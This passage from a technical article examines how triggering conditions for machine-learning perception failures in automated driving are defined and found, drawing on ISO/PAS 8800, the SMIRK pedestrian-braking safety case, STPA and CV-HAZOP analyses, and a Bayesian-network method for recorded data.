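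Other root causes include incorrect labels in the training data and differences between the computer used to train the network and the one in the car. A hardware fault can produce the same AI error as a lack of training images of rain. An engineer therefore can't tell from a missed detection alone whether ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 applies, and has to trace it to its cause.

Annex D.2 of ISO 21448 already gave some guidance on machine learning. ISO says the 2024 specification harmonises that annex's concepts and extends them in three areas: defining safety requirements for machine learning, analysing its safety, and producing evidence during development and operation.

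ISO acknowledges that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for it to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that its AI system is safe. Developers can use the causal model to help organise that argument, but not to determine how much heavy rain the training data should contain.

### Inputs described by meaning and by form

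*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report that the British standards body BSI published in January 2025, applies the specification to a network that detects traffic signs. One of the first tasks is to define the network's input space, which Hawkins does in two ways. The *semantic* input space describes inputs by meaning, such as roads, signs and weather, and follows the operational design domain. The *syntactic* input space describes them by form, such as the size and resolution of the pictures.

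Developers can use a description by meaning to decide which data to collect. Hawkins lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three for how much of the sign is hidden and three for damage to it. That makes 1,728 combinations, and one of the data requirements is to include samples of every viable one. The project's data set has about 52,000 pictures and 43 classes of sign. If every combination were viable, there would be about 30 pictures per combination, which is fewer than one for each class of sign. The set had too little heavy rain, and the developers filled the gap with synthetic pictures. They used simple mathematical models to produce fog and generative AI to produce glare and rain.

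When a triggering condition is described by the form of the input, a computer can check each input for it automatically. In Hawkins's design, the software that prepares the images can reject one that is too dark or noisy or has dead pixels, and the vehicle can then enter a safe state. This check does not require knowing whether a tunnel or a dirty lens made the image dark.

Test settings can be difficult to translate into road conditions. To test the network in fog, the developers added artificial haze to pictures and increased it until the network no longer met its requirement. The chosen network passed up to a haze level of 0.5. But 0.5 is a setting of the image-processing method, while drivers and weather services describe fog by visibility in metres. Before the developers can restrict the function in fog, somebody has to establish what visibility corresponds to 0.5 with the car's own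 camera.

Some triggering conditions can be described only by the form of the input. Nolte and colleagues note that networks are so non-linear that a slight change in the input can change the output significantly. Suppose a detector reports a sign only if its confidence score is at least 0.45. With a plain wall behind the sign, the score is 0.47. With a certain pattern of leaves and camera noise, the score drops to 0.43 and the detector doesn't report the sign. "Foliage behind the sign" is too broad a description, because most foliage has no such effect, and no ordinary word picks out the patterns that do. Sensor artefacts such as compression blocks or faint bands across the picture are a little easier to describe because camera engineers have names for them, though a traffic safety analyst may still not think of them.

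These nameless conditions also make it harder to estimate exposure. A developer can count road signs on bends from a map without running the driving system, but the only known way to recognise a harmful leaf pattern is to run the network on the picture and see whether it fails. The practical alternative is again to estimate the share of failures within a named class, such as signs in front of foliage, though the developer can't tell from this estimate what to repair.

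### The stop-sign requirement

Hawkins derives the requirements for stop signs from the needs of the whole vehicle. A safety analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. That limit and the number of signs the car is likely to meet over the same distance give the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames during each approach, so the network has several chances to detect the sign. The system's architect specifies in how many frames the network must detect it, and the car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how early those detections must occur.

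The network must detect stop signs on the car's path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. A second requirement limits the position error to 1.2 metres. A third seems to allow false detections in up to 1% of frames. At ten frames per second, that would be one false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the decision software should wait for several detections before braking.

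For training and testing, Hawkins replaces the three requirements with one score, the *mean average precision*, which combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. The score has to be at least 0.90. Hawkins points out that developers then have to show that a network with this score meets the original requirements. This is necessary because a network might reach 0.90 with very accurate boxes but still miss too many signs.

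The 95% and the number of signs missed per 1,000 miles also cannot be calculated from each other. Hawkins gives no figure for the permitted number of misses or for the frames needed per sign. Even with both figures, the calculation would require knowing how the failed frames are distributed over the approaches.

### Why misses come in runs

Suppose the car has ten frames in which to detect each stop sign, and the network misses the sign in 5% of frames on average. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. A car that passed 20 stop signs a day would miss one completely about once in 1.4 billion years.

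Successive frames show the same sign in the same weather through the same lens, so whatever causes one miss is likely to cause the next. Suppose some condition, perhaps low sun behind the sign, is present on 1% of approaches and raises the miss rate per frame to 90%. For the average miss rate to be 5%, the rate on all other approaches has to be (0.05 − 0.01 × 0.9) / 0.99, or about 4.1%.

| Type of approach | Share of approaches | Frames with a miss | Approaches with ten misses in ten frames |
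|---|---|---|---|
| Without the condition | 99% | 4.1% | practically none |
| With the condition | 1% | 90% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 0.35% |

The car now completely misses about one sign in 290. At 20 signs a day, this happens roughly every two weeks, although the network still meets the 95% requirement exactly.

Requiring several detections, to guard against false ones, makes the problem worse. If the car brakes only after the network detects the sign in at least three of the ten frames, it fails to brake in 93% of the approaches with the condition, or 0.93% of all approaches. If misses were independent and had the same average rate, the figure would be below one in 100 million. The rule almost triples the number of missed signs, and the average miss rate per frame does not reflect this increase.

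Misses that occur together can also be harmless. A car at 48 km/h covers the last 80 metres to a sign in six seconds, or 60 frames at ten per second. If the network misses each sign in the first three frames, when the sign is small and far away, and detects it in the rest, the miss rate is again 5%, but the car still stops comfortably at every sign.

The danger therefore depends on how long a run of misses lasts and when it occurs. A *hazardous error sequence* is a series of errors over time that causes hazardous behaviour, even if no single error in it would. A car at 72 km/h covers 20 metres per second. It needs about 67 metres to stop with comfortable braking at 3 m/s², and about 29 metres with hard braking at 7 m/s². If the network is supposed to detect the sign at 80 metres, the car can miss it for the first 0.6 seconds, or six frames, and still brake comfortably. From the seventh to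 the twenty-fifth frame, each further miss means the car must brake harder, which may endanger a car behind. After that, the car can no longer stop before the line.

Software that tracks objects between frames can bridge short gaps after the first detection, but it can't help with a sign that the network has not yet detected. A more useful requirement would therefore limit the share of approaches to a sign on which the network misses it for too many frames in a row. The developer would have to test this on complete approaches, since the length of a run of misses can't be measured from single pictures of different places.

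### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues published a full safety case with enough detail to examine these effects. Their system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They chose an operational design domain with ideal conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Even so, the safety case required 34 kinds of evidence and other documents.

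SMIRK first uses radar to find any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network compresses and reconstructs the picture. A large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the picture is unlike the training data, so SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake. This monitor is meant to prevent unnecessary braking for objects such as traffic cones. Borg and colleagues considered such braking very hard for a driver to control, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed.

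The pictures came from 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple geometric shapes. Of the simulator's eight human figures, Borg and colleagues used three to train the detector (two men and a woman in casual or business clothes) and kept three for the final verification (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker). The only child was a boy, and there was no female construction worker. The written requirement was to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, so here too the data defined pedestrians more narrowly than the requirement did.

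| Result on the verification pictures | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

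The detector alone produced too many false detections. The monitor solved this and rejected all the geometric shapes, but it also increased the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All of the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to react. More than 90% of them were in the male pedestrian group, which in the verification data consists of the construction worker. Missed detections of him rose from 54 to 2,600, or from 0.08% to 3.8% of his pictures, probably because his clothes did not resemble anything in the training data. If so, the countermeasure for one hazard created a triggering condition for another, and it affects people who often work on roads.

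The requirement on five-frame sequences is meant to limit runs of misses. As written, it requires that in 99% of these sequences the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one frame, so 1% can have more misses. But Borg and colleagues use a limit of 3% in their table of results. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, so the system meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement.

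The same figures show how strongly the misses cluster. Without the monitor, the detector missed about 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more, but the actual share was about 70 times as high. With the monitor, the miss rate was about 2%. If those misses were independent, 0.37% of sequences would contain two or more, but the actual share was about six times as high.

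The clustering is probably due in part to misses at the edge of the picture, because a person who walks into view is at the edge for several frames in a row. The detector missed the pedestrian in 165 (16%) of the 1,031 pictures in which the pedestrian was entering or leaving the view. Its misses within 50 metres also totalled 165, which suggests that these were mostly or entirely the same cases.

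In operation, SMIRK can also repeat a single error across many frames. Once the monitor has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later frames contain. This is reasonable for a traffic cone when only one object can appear at a time, but if the monitor wrongly rejects a construction worker once, the car won't brake for him.

The tests of the complete system did not reveal this. Borg and colleagues selected 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK also succeeded in variants of the same scenarios with small random changes. Only four of the 25 scenarios included the construction worker, and four or even eight successes are little evidence against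 a failure that may affect a few per cent of encounters.

Errors in single frames can also make a system look worse than it is. Borg and colleagues count a box as a false detection if it overlaps too little with the true box, even if it contains a pedestrian. Most of the false detections that remained after the monitor were of this kind and involved distant children, for whom braking would have been correct.

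### How much of the analysis is specific to AI

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at Qualcomm, argues that learned components need additional safety analysis. Its example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Learned perception software helps determine whether the car is on a motorway, and could mistake a similar road nearby for one. ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management here, because the driver remains responsible, but ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the residual risk. The paper traces the hazard to a possible learning problem and derives requirements for the perception software from ISO/PAS 8800.

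One of these requirements sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification per ten hours. Another requires at least five outputs per second, or 180,000 in ten hours. An error rate of 1% would allow 1,800 wrong outputs in that time. If each wrong output counts as a false classification, the ten-hour limit is 1,800 times stricter than the 99% limit and makes it redundant. If a whole run of wrong outputs counts as one false classification, the software could be wrong continuously for six minutes and still meet both limits. Requirements written specifically for AI can therefore have the same weakness as the 95% figure for stop signs.

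Nolte and colleagues think that standards and research separate AI too strictly from other technologies. They argue that much of the difficulty comes from the *open context*, which means that developers cannot foresee every situation on public roads, whatever technology they use. They propose starting with the vehicle's behaviour and only later asking whether a hardware fault, a sensor's limit or a learned component might cause a hazard.

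In an example from Nolte and colleagues, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is to continue at a speed that leaves no time to stop. They find that the specification does not mention hidden areas that may contain people, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. This part of the analysis does not depend on AI. They then consider what it means for a learned component and conclude that the training data must contain marked examples of hidden areas.

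This order of work is sensible and would have helped with the deer, since an analyst who asks what could be on a country road will probably think of animals before looking at any data. But the example suits the method, because a hidden pedestrian is a condition that people can name. Even after a condition has been named, a detector can still fail on it. SMIRK's data requirements included pedestrians who were only partly visible, but its detector still missed 16% of those at the edge of the picture. An analysis of the vehicle's behaviour also would not have predicted that the monitor would reject a construction worker.

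Nolte and colleagues accept that the adequacy of a data set and the performance of a trained network are problems specific to AI, and ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes an analysis of the vehicle. The two positions differ mainly on where more work is needed. For Nolte and colleagues, the weak point is the connection between the vehicle level and the AI level, because ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability but provides no method for it. The stop-sign case supports them, since the step from misses per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames is the one for which Hawkins gives no numbers. But SMIRK shows that a developer also has to test the network on particular groups of inputs, whatever the analysis of the vehicle has found.

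### Driving models trained end to end

All these examples assume a component with a defined task, such as finding signs or pedestrians. In a driving model trained *end to end*, a single network learns, largely from recordings of driving, to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. The network may not produce an intermediate list of detected objects, in which case the requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames cannot be applied.

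An end-to-end model hides the intermediate steps between a triggering condition and the car's behaviour. If a conventional car drives past a stop sign, engineers can check whether the detector included the sign in its list of objects. If it did, they look for the problem in the planner, and otherwise in the detector. With an end-to-end model, they observe only that the car did not stop. The network may have failed to register the sign, or it may have learned from drivers who rolled through junctions without stopping. The first problem calls for more pictures of signs in difficult conditions and the second for better examples of driving. The distinction between single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies also loses much of its use, because there are no separate elements whose errors could coincide.

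Errors are also harder to define. A picture either contains a stop sign or does not, but there are many acceptable ways to drive through a junction, and a path that differs from the recorded one may be just as safe. Developers therefore need criteria for the behaviour itself, such as whether the car stopped before the line and how hard it braked. The proposal by Nolte and colleagues suits these models well because the first steps of its analysis do not depend on how the system works inside. The analysis can identify the hazardous behaviour and the scenarios in which it matters, but not what in the network causes the behaviour.

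Developers can train an end-to-end model to output detected objects in addition to the path. Engineers can test these outputs, but a model that detects a stop sign may not have used the sign to choose the path. A separate component with a narrow task is easier to analyse. The perception software in the Qualcomm paper outputs a confidence score for whether the car is inside its operational design domain, and the car alerts the driver and slows down if the score falls too low. A developer could run the same check alongside an end-to-end model and test it separately, though it would protect only against leaving the domain, not against errors within it.

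Retraining an end-to-end model to stop more reliably at signs may also change how it follows other cars or passes cyclists, so developers then have to retest every behaviour on which the safety argument relies. If they retrain a separate sign detector instead, the planner's program stays the same, and they can test how it reacts to the new detector's errors.

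## Deriving triggering conditions by safety analysis

Engineers can work out some triggering conditions from a system's design before they test anything. Clause 7 of ISO 21448 calls for a systematic analysis, which can be *deductive* or *inductive*. A deductive analysis starts with a hazardous behaviour, such as not braking for a pedestrian, and identifies its possible causes. An inductive analysis starts with a known cause, such as a camera that low sun can dazzle, and identifies what the vehicle might do as a result.

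Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* that ISO mainly outlines the inductive direction. The inductive direction hardly helps analysts find new triggering conditions, because it starts from known ones. The deductive direction can lead to new conditions, but only for hazardous behaviours that somebody has thought of.

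### System-theoretic process analysis

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a deductive method that models a system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. An accident can happen even if every part works, because a controller may issue the wrong command if it receives wrong information. An annex of ISO 21448 includes a partial example of STPA. Graubohm and colleagues, at the Technical University of Braunschweig, applied the method more fully to a driverless car.

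The first of its four steps is to name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Graubohm and colleagues chose death or injury as the only loss, and the car coming closer to a pedestrian than an adequate minimum distance as the only hazard. They then listed two ways the car could cause this hazard. It may fail to stop for a pedestrian in its lane, or leave its lane towards a pedestrian nearby.

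In the second step, analysts draw the control structure. In this car, a planner specifies a trajectory and a motion controller turns it into commands for the steering and brakes. Sensors report the result, and a remote operator can also take control.

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. For each command, analysts ask what would happen if the controller did not give it, gave it wrongly, gave it too early or too late, or applied it for too long or too short a time. A brake command, for example, might be missing, too weak or too late, or the controller might release the brake before the car has stopped. Graubohm and colleagues found 14 unsafe control actions and set aside two that involved errors by the remote operator.

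In the fourth step, analysts describe *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might act unsafely and how this leads to the loss. The motion controller might give no brake command because its computer has failed, because the estimate of the car's own motion is wrong, or because the perception system has supplied wrong information. Graubohm and colleagues also distinguished between a pedestrian who has been in the lane for some time and one who has just stepped into it. They arrived at 103 loss scenarios and discarded 48 that could not involve a triggering condition, mostly failures of computers or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers.

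STPA normally ends here, so Graubohm and colleagues added a fifth step. For each of the remaining 55 scenarios, they looked for conditions around the car that could cause it, and wrote down the functional insufficiency that connects the two. In one scenario, the car reacts too late to a person because the perception system gives it wrong information. The triggering condition is low sun, and the insufficiency is that the sensors are too easily dazzled.

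Graubohm and colleagues named 18 triggering conditions, including rain, a wet road, a dirty road and a dirty vehicle. Some of these could contribute to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible triggering conditions. The analysis adds a record of which commands and components each condition could affect, which helps developers decide where to put a countermeasure. Most engineers could have named rain and low sun without the analysis. The total of 18 depends partly on how conditions are grouped, because Graubohm and colleagues used broader categories than ISO, which lists sleet, hail, falling snow and lying snow separately.

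They consider the list of hazardous behaviours the most critical part of the analysis. If the list omits a behaviour, the analysis also misses the commands that would cause it and every triggering condition behind those commands. Their own list may have such a gap, since neither of its two behaviours clearly covers a stationary car that sets off while a pedestrian is standing in front of it.

### The highway chauffeur study

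*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), published by the US Department of Transportation, analyzes more than one hazard of a generic "highway chauffeur". This Level 3 system drives on divided highways at up to about 130 km/h. The driver does not have to watch the road but must be ready to take over on request. The study was purely analytical, with no simulation or road tests.

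Becker and colleagues first listed the known limits of the camera, the radar, the maps and the algorithms, then used STPA to look for further causes. They also listed the contexts in which the system might give each command. A takeover request, for instance, has nine contexts, because the driver may be attentive, inattentive or in an unknown state, and the car may be well inside its operational design domain, approaching its limit or at it. Adjusting the position in the lane and changing lanes have eight contexts each. Applying six guide words for ways a command can go wrong to these 25 contexts gave the analysts 150 combinations to check for the system's commands alone.

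They found 81 triggering events, as the 2019 specification called them. Of these, 59 came from limits of the system and 22 from foreseeable misuse and the interface with the driver.

| Where the event arises | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 10 | Lane markings have little contrast with the road |
| Radar | 6 | A film of water covers the antenna |
| Satellite positioning and maps | 4 | The map is out of date |
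| Algorithms | 35 | The car follows a swerving vehicle because the lane markings are unclear |
| System as a whole | 4 | Worn tyres change how the car responds |
| Controls and driver monitoring | 12 | The system misjudges whether the driver is attentive |
| Driver | 10 | The driver switches the system off without noticing a car nearby |

To prompt ideas, Becker and colleagues compiled 210 variables from the 2019 specification, an earlier description of operational design domains and the US database of fatal crashes. The crash database was particularly useful for the behaviour of other road users, and the idea for the swerving vehicle in the table came from it. It is probably less useful for conditions that confuse only a machine, since nearly all the drivers in it were human.

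Many of the 81 events would not count as triggering conditions under the 2022 standard. One is that the position algorithm "incorrectly determines the host vehicle position in the lane", which is an output insufficiency. A test engineer cannot set it up on a track without knowing what causes it. Another is a driver who is asleep when the system hands back control, which ISO now treats as indirect misuse. Graubohm and colleagues found a similar mixture in ISO's own STPA example, which ends with "causal factors" and does not specify which are triggering conditions.

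The two groups also disagree about how much STPA helps to find hazards. Becker and colleagues derived their four hazards, such as leaving the lane or changing into an occupied one, from the unsafe control actions. Graubohm and colleagues object that STPA needs a list of hazards at the start and contributes little to finding them. Their objection seems right for a new kind of vehicle. An analyst who examines the commands for a lane change will easily find the hazard of an occupied lane, but not a hazard that involves a command missing from the model.

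ISO stresses that analysts should be able to trace each triggering condition to its consequences, which is difficult even with 81 entries. Four of the events refer to a hazard H6 and none refers to H4, although the final list of hazards ends at H4. H6 is probably an old number, since the analysts had considered two further hazards and dropped them. Graubohm and colleagues tried two software tools for STPA but found that neither could document the links adequately, so they built their own tables.

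### From events to scenarios

The 2019 specification did not define how specific a triggering event should be. Becker and colleagues note that its examples range from general ones, such as "special road conditions" that produce radar echoes, to specific ones, such as heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors. They kept their own events general and showed how to refine them. For example, "Lane markings have little contrast with the road" can be refined into events such as raised studs instead of painted lines, a change from asphalt to concrete, or short markings in roadworks.

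An appendix assigns the variables to the events. For poor lane markings, nine variables could cause the problem directly, including snow, a wet surface and raised studs. Another eight, such as a curve, a narrow lane or a merging lane, could make the situation more difficult. Pairing each cause with each complication gives 72 scenarios for this one event, such as raised studs on a left-hand curve. A developer would still have to choose the speed, the curve radius and the positions of other vehicles before running any of them.

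### Working up from the parts of a function

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, from the Virtual Vehicle research centre in Graz, describes an inductive method for analysing the emergency brake of a small robot vehicle that detects obstacles with four lidars. The method divides the function into sensing, perception algorithms, decision and actuation. Safety engineers then take potential triggering conditions from a database and discuss with the developers which part each one would affect and how.

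| Condition | Part affected | Effect on the part | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow, visibility below 500 m | Sensing | The lidars' range becomes too short | Collision |
| Heavy fog, visibility below 200 m | Sensing | Fog particles appear as objects | Unnecessary braking |
| Heavy rain, more than 7.6 mm per hour | Actuation | The wet road lengthens the braking distance | Collision |

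The division makes it easier to choose a countermeasure. An additional radar could help in snow, but it would not shorten the braking distance on a wet road. For rain, the paper proposes detecting the weather and braking earlier.

The rain entry is simple enough to calculate. The robot brakes when its distance to an object falls to

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b,

where v is its speed, ρ its response time, a the greatest acceleration it could reach during that time and b the braking it can count on. With the paper's values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², d is about 40 metres. Suppose the robot is driving at a constant 50 km/h on a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s². It travels 14 metres before it responds and needs another 32 metres to stop, so it hits the object at about 21 km/h. The 40 metres are enough only if the robot can brake at 3.7 m/s² or more.

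This threshold is more useful than the entry "heavy rain" because it also covers ice, wet leaves, spilled oil and any other slippery surface missing from the list. An analyst who can state a component's limit in physical terms therefore does not have to name every condition that exceeds it. This works well for brakes and radar range, but a neural network usually has no such formula for its limits.

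In its first round, the method adds only one triggering condition at a time to the nominal scenario. This makes causes easier to identify, but it can miss conditions that are harmless alone and dangerous together. Suppose that snowfall reduces the range of the lidars to 42 metres, which is still enough for the robot to stop on a dry road. Suppose also that the robot has learned to brake earlier on slippery roads, which in clear weather prevents the collision described above. On a slippery road in snowfall, the robot detects the object at 42 metres but needs 46 metres to stop.

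Analysts can also apply clause 7 to a single component before they know which vehicle will use it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* does this for a trajectory planner and uses the results to improve the planner's safety concept.

### Grouping the conditions

Most databases of triggering conditions sort them by source. The categories differ in detail but usually cover five sources, which the highway chauffeur study can illustrate.

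| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Environment | Glare, black ice, crosswind |
| Infrastructure | Worn lane markings, skid marks that look like lane markings |
| Interference | Tall buildings that reflect satellite signals, metal gratings that reflect radar |
| Other road users | A swerving vehicle ahead, a pedestrian in dark clothing |
| Own vehicle | An attached trailer, worn tyres |

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) describes a different grouping from SAKURA, a research project funded by the Japanese government. SAKURA groups conditions by whether they disturb traffic, perception or vehicle motion. Rain belongs in two of these groups because it can obscure the camera's view and reduce the tyres' grip. Grouping by source is convenient for collecting conditions and estimating how often they occur. SAKURA's grouping is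 better for choosing a test, since a wet track may be enough to test the brakes but not the camera.

Analysts can use either grouping to find an empty category, such as when a list includes many weather conditions but none involving the vehicle itself. The groupings don't help them find what is missing from a category that already has entries.

### Guide words for computer vision

Engineers in the chemical industry developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which uses guide words more extensively than STPA does. Analysts divide a system into parts and list each part's parameters, such as temperature or pressure. They combine every parameter with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse", and ask what each combination would mean and what damage it could do.

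*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to computer vision. It followed the path of light from its sources through the air to objects, then through the lens and electronics to the algorithm. It defined a hazard as anything along this path that causes a loss of information. It also added guide words for patterns in space and time.

One entry applies the guide word "spatial periodic" to the positions of objects, meaning that the objects stand at regular intervals. Objects of the same kind then form a regular pattern in the image, and the hazard is that the algorithm confuses one with another.

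Iron railings can cause a car with two cameras side by side to misjudge distance. The car calculates distance from how far an object shifts between the two pictures. The distance is fB/s, where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. If f is 1,000 and B is 0.3 metres, railings 20 metres away shift by 15 pixels. If the bars are 10 centimetres apart, they appear 5 pixels apart in each picture. An algorithm that matches a bar in one picture with its neighbour in the other obtains a shift of 10 or 20 pixels, and places the railings 30 or 15 metres away. This analysis gives a developer a potential triggering condition to test, namely railings across the road ahead, for example at the end of a street.

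Zendel and colleagues paired 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. At least three people analysed each part of the path independently and then compared their results. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, for example, "more" light sources can overexpose the picture or remove shadows that an algorithm relies on. The final list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year.

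The list is general, so developers have to select the entries that apply to their system. Six experts did this for vision with two cameras and kept 289 entries. They then looked for these hazards in three public collections of test images. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained 76 of them, or 26%, and two collections of indoor scenes contained 57 and 34. Many effects of the air, the sensor and multiple light sources were missing from all three. An algorithm could therefore score well on these collections without being tested on many of the listed hazards.

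Zendel and colleagues also checked whether the hazards cause errors. They marked the affected areas in the pictures and ran six algorithms on all three collections. In every case, the error rate in the marked areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate in the whole picture. In randomly placed areas of the same size, it was about the same as in the whole picture. The result for KITTI is less certain, because the laser that measured the true distances had trouble with some of the same surfaces as the algorithms, and more than 60% of the marked areas had no reference value.

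This is good evidence that experts can name conditions that matter. It is weaker evidence that the guide words help, because Zendel and colleagues did not compare their experts with others who marked difficult areas without the list. The six algorithms also did not include any neural networks, which may have difficulty with different conditions.

Chambers (2025), in a presentation for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, proposes additional guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". For a pedestrian detector, "overconfidence" would prompt analysts to ask what happens if the detector gives a wrong result a high score, which can reveal the need for a second sensor. However, the word describes the error but not the image that causes it, so analysts still have to find the triggering condition another way.

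Language models could greatly reduce the effort of this kind of analysis, because they can propose meanings for 884 combinations far more quickly than nine experts can. Experts would still have to sort the proposals, which is a large part of the work. Of the 947 entries, 552 did not apply to vision with two cameras, and the experts could not decide about another 106. A model trained on published safety analyses may also tend to repeat the conditions already in them.

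### What analysis leaves out

All these methods can find only conditions that somebody can name, so they cannot find triggers such as the leaf patterns that make a network miss a stop sign. Even conditions that can be named form too many combinations for experts to discuss one by one. The 210 variables of the highway chauffeur study form 21,945 pairs and about 1.5 million groups of three, and far too many remain even after excluding the many impossible ones, such as daylight with darkness. The number of causes also grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. The University of York cites an STPA of a lane-centring system that identified over 1,000 unique causal factors.

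Analysts also cannot use a method itself to show that they have found every triggering condition. A guide-word table with no empty cells is complete only for the parameters and guide words the analysts chose. The CV-HAZOP list has grown since 2015, and *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* puts it at over 1,000 entries. Becker and colleagues expected their list of variables to grow too, and warned against using it as a checklist. If independent teams compare their lists and find very little overlap, many conditions are probably still missing, but a large overlap may only mean that the teams had similar training and experience.

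Graubohm and colleagues concede that it is still unclear how to verify that an STPA is thorough or how to apply it to a complete vehicle. They reject the stronger criticism that the method is random brainstorming. They argue that it is systematic because it searches for the causes of specific unsafe commands, and that developers can use it to check and extend a list that experts have drawn up from experience. This is a fair answer, although the search still depends on what the analysts know about sensors and roads.

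The best argument for these methods is that they help developers decide what to test. Zendel and colleagues treat each hazard missing from an image collection as an informal specification for a new test case. Experts interviewed by Becker and colleagues combine analysis with road tests in a similar way. If a test drive reveals an unfamiliar combination of surroundings, they add a behaviour they know to be difficult, such as another car cutting in, without waiting to encounter both at once on the road.

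An analysis can be useful even if it does not identify the exact triggering condition. An STPA of SMIRK, the experimental pedestrian brake, would probably include a loss scenario in which the monitor rejects a real pedestrian. That scenario would have given the developers a good reason to test the complete system with many kinds of clothing, even though it would not have identified the construction worker specifically.

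## Finding triggering conditions in recorded data

Developers can look for triggering conditions that analysts have missed by running a perception network on recorded drives and comparing its output with human-checked labels. Some errors will have a familiar explanation, such as a car mostly hidden behind a lorry. Others may point to triggering conditions the analysts missed. It is difficult to tell the two apart without inspecting every error.

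### A statistical model of the known conditions

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, by Ahmad Adee and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern, represents the known conditions in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. The method looks for scenes that the Bayesian network explains badly. In the case study, the Bayesian network describes the errors of a neural network that uses four roof-mounted lidars to detect cars, mostly on European highways.

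Experts first drew the diagram. The weather affects the road surface and the light, and these two affect reflections. Reflections, *occlusion* (something hides part of the car) and *truncation* (part of the car is outside the field of view) then affect whether the detector misses a car. The probability of any combination of values is the product of one factor per variable,

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ).

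The second step is to learn these factors from 80% of the data by counting. If 2,000 cars in the training data are largely hidden and the detector misses 800 of them, the probability of a miss for such cars is 0.4.

The third step is to measure how surprising each record in the other 20% is, using a p-value. A record is one labelled car with its conditions and the detector's result. Its p-value is the share of training records whose results were at least as improbable under the model. Many records have the same probability, so the method gives each record a range of p-values instead of a single one. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 training records and occlusion as the only condition.

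| Car and result | Training records | Learned probability | Range of p-values | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible, missed | 160 | 0.02 | 0–1.6% | 1 |
| Largely hidden, missed | 800 | 0.40 | 1.6–9.6% | 0.42 |
| Largely hidden, detected | 1,200 | 0.60 | 9.6–21.6% | 0 |
| Fully visible, detected | 7,840 | 0.98 | 21.6–100% | 0 |

The Bosch team set the significance level at 5%. A record counts fully if its whole range is below 5%, and not at all if the whole range is above. If the range includes 5%, the record counts in proportion to the part of the range below 5%. The method then adds up these counts for each scene and flags the scene if the total exceeds 5% of the number of records. In a scene with 20 cars, the total has to exceed 1, so two missed cars in full view are enough to flag it, as are three missed cars that were largely hidden.

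On average, the tests flagged 3.68% of the scenes, few enough for experts to inspect individually. The team repeated the random division of the data and had experts examine the repetition with the most flagged scenes. For missed detections, that repetition had 62 flagged scenes. The experts suggested a new triggering condition in 33 and found no explanation for the other 29. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions in 20 scenes each, and cars loaded on a trailer in five. In eight scenes they suspected a labeling mistake, which is not a triggering condition.

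In the last step, the team changed the diagram, learned the probabilities again and repeated the test.

| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed detections | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
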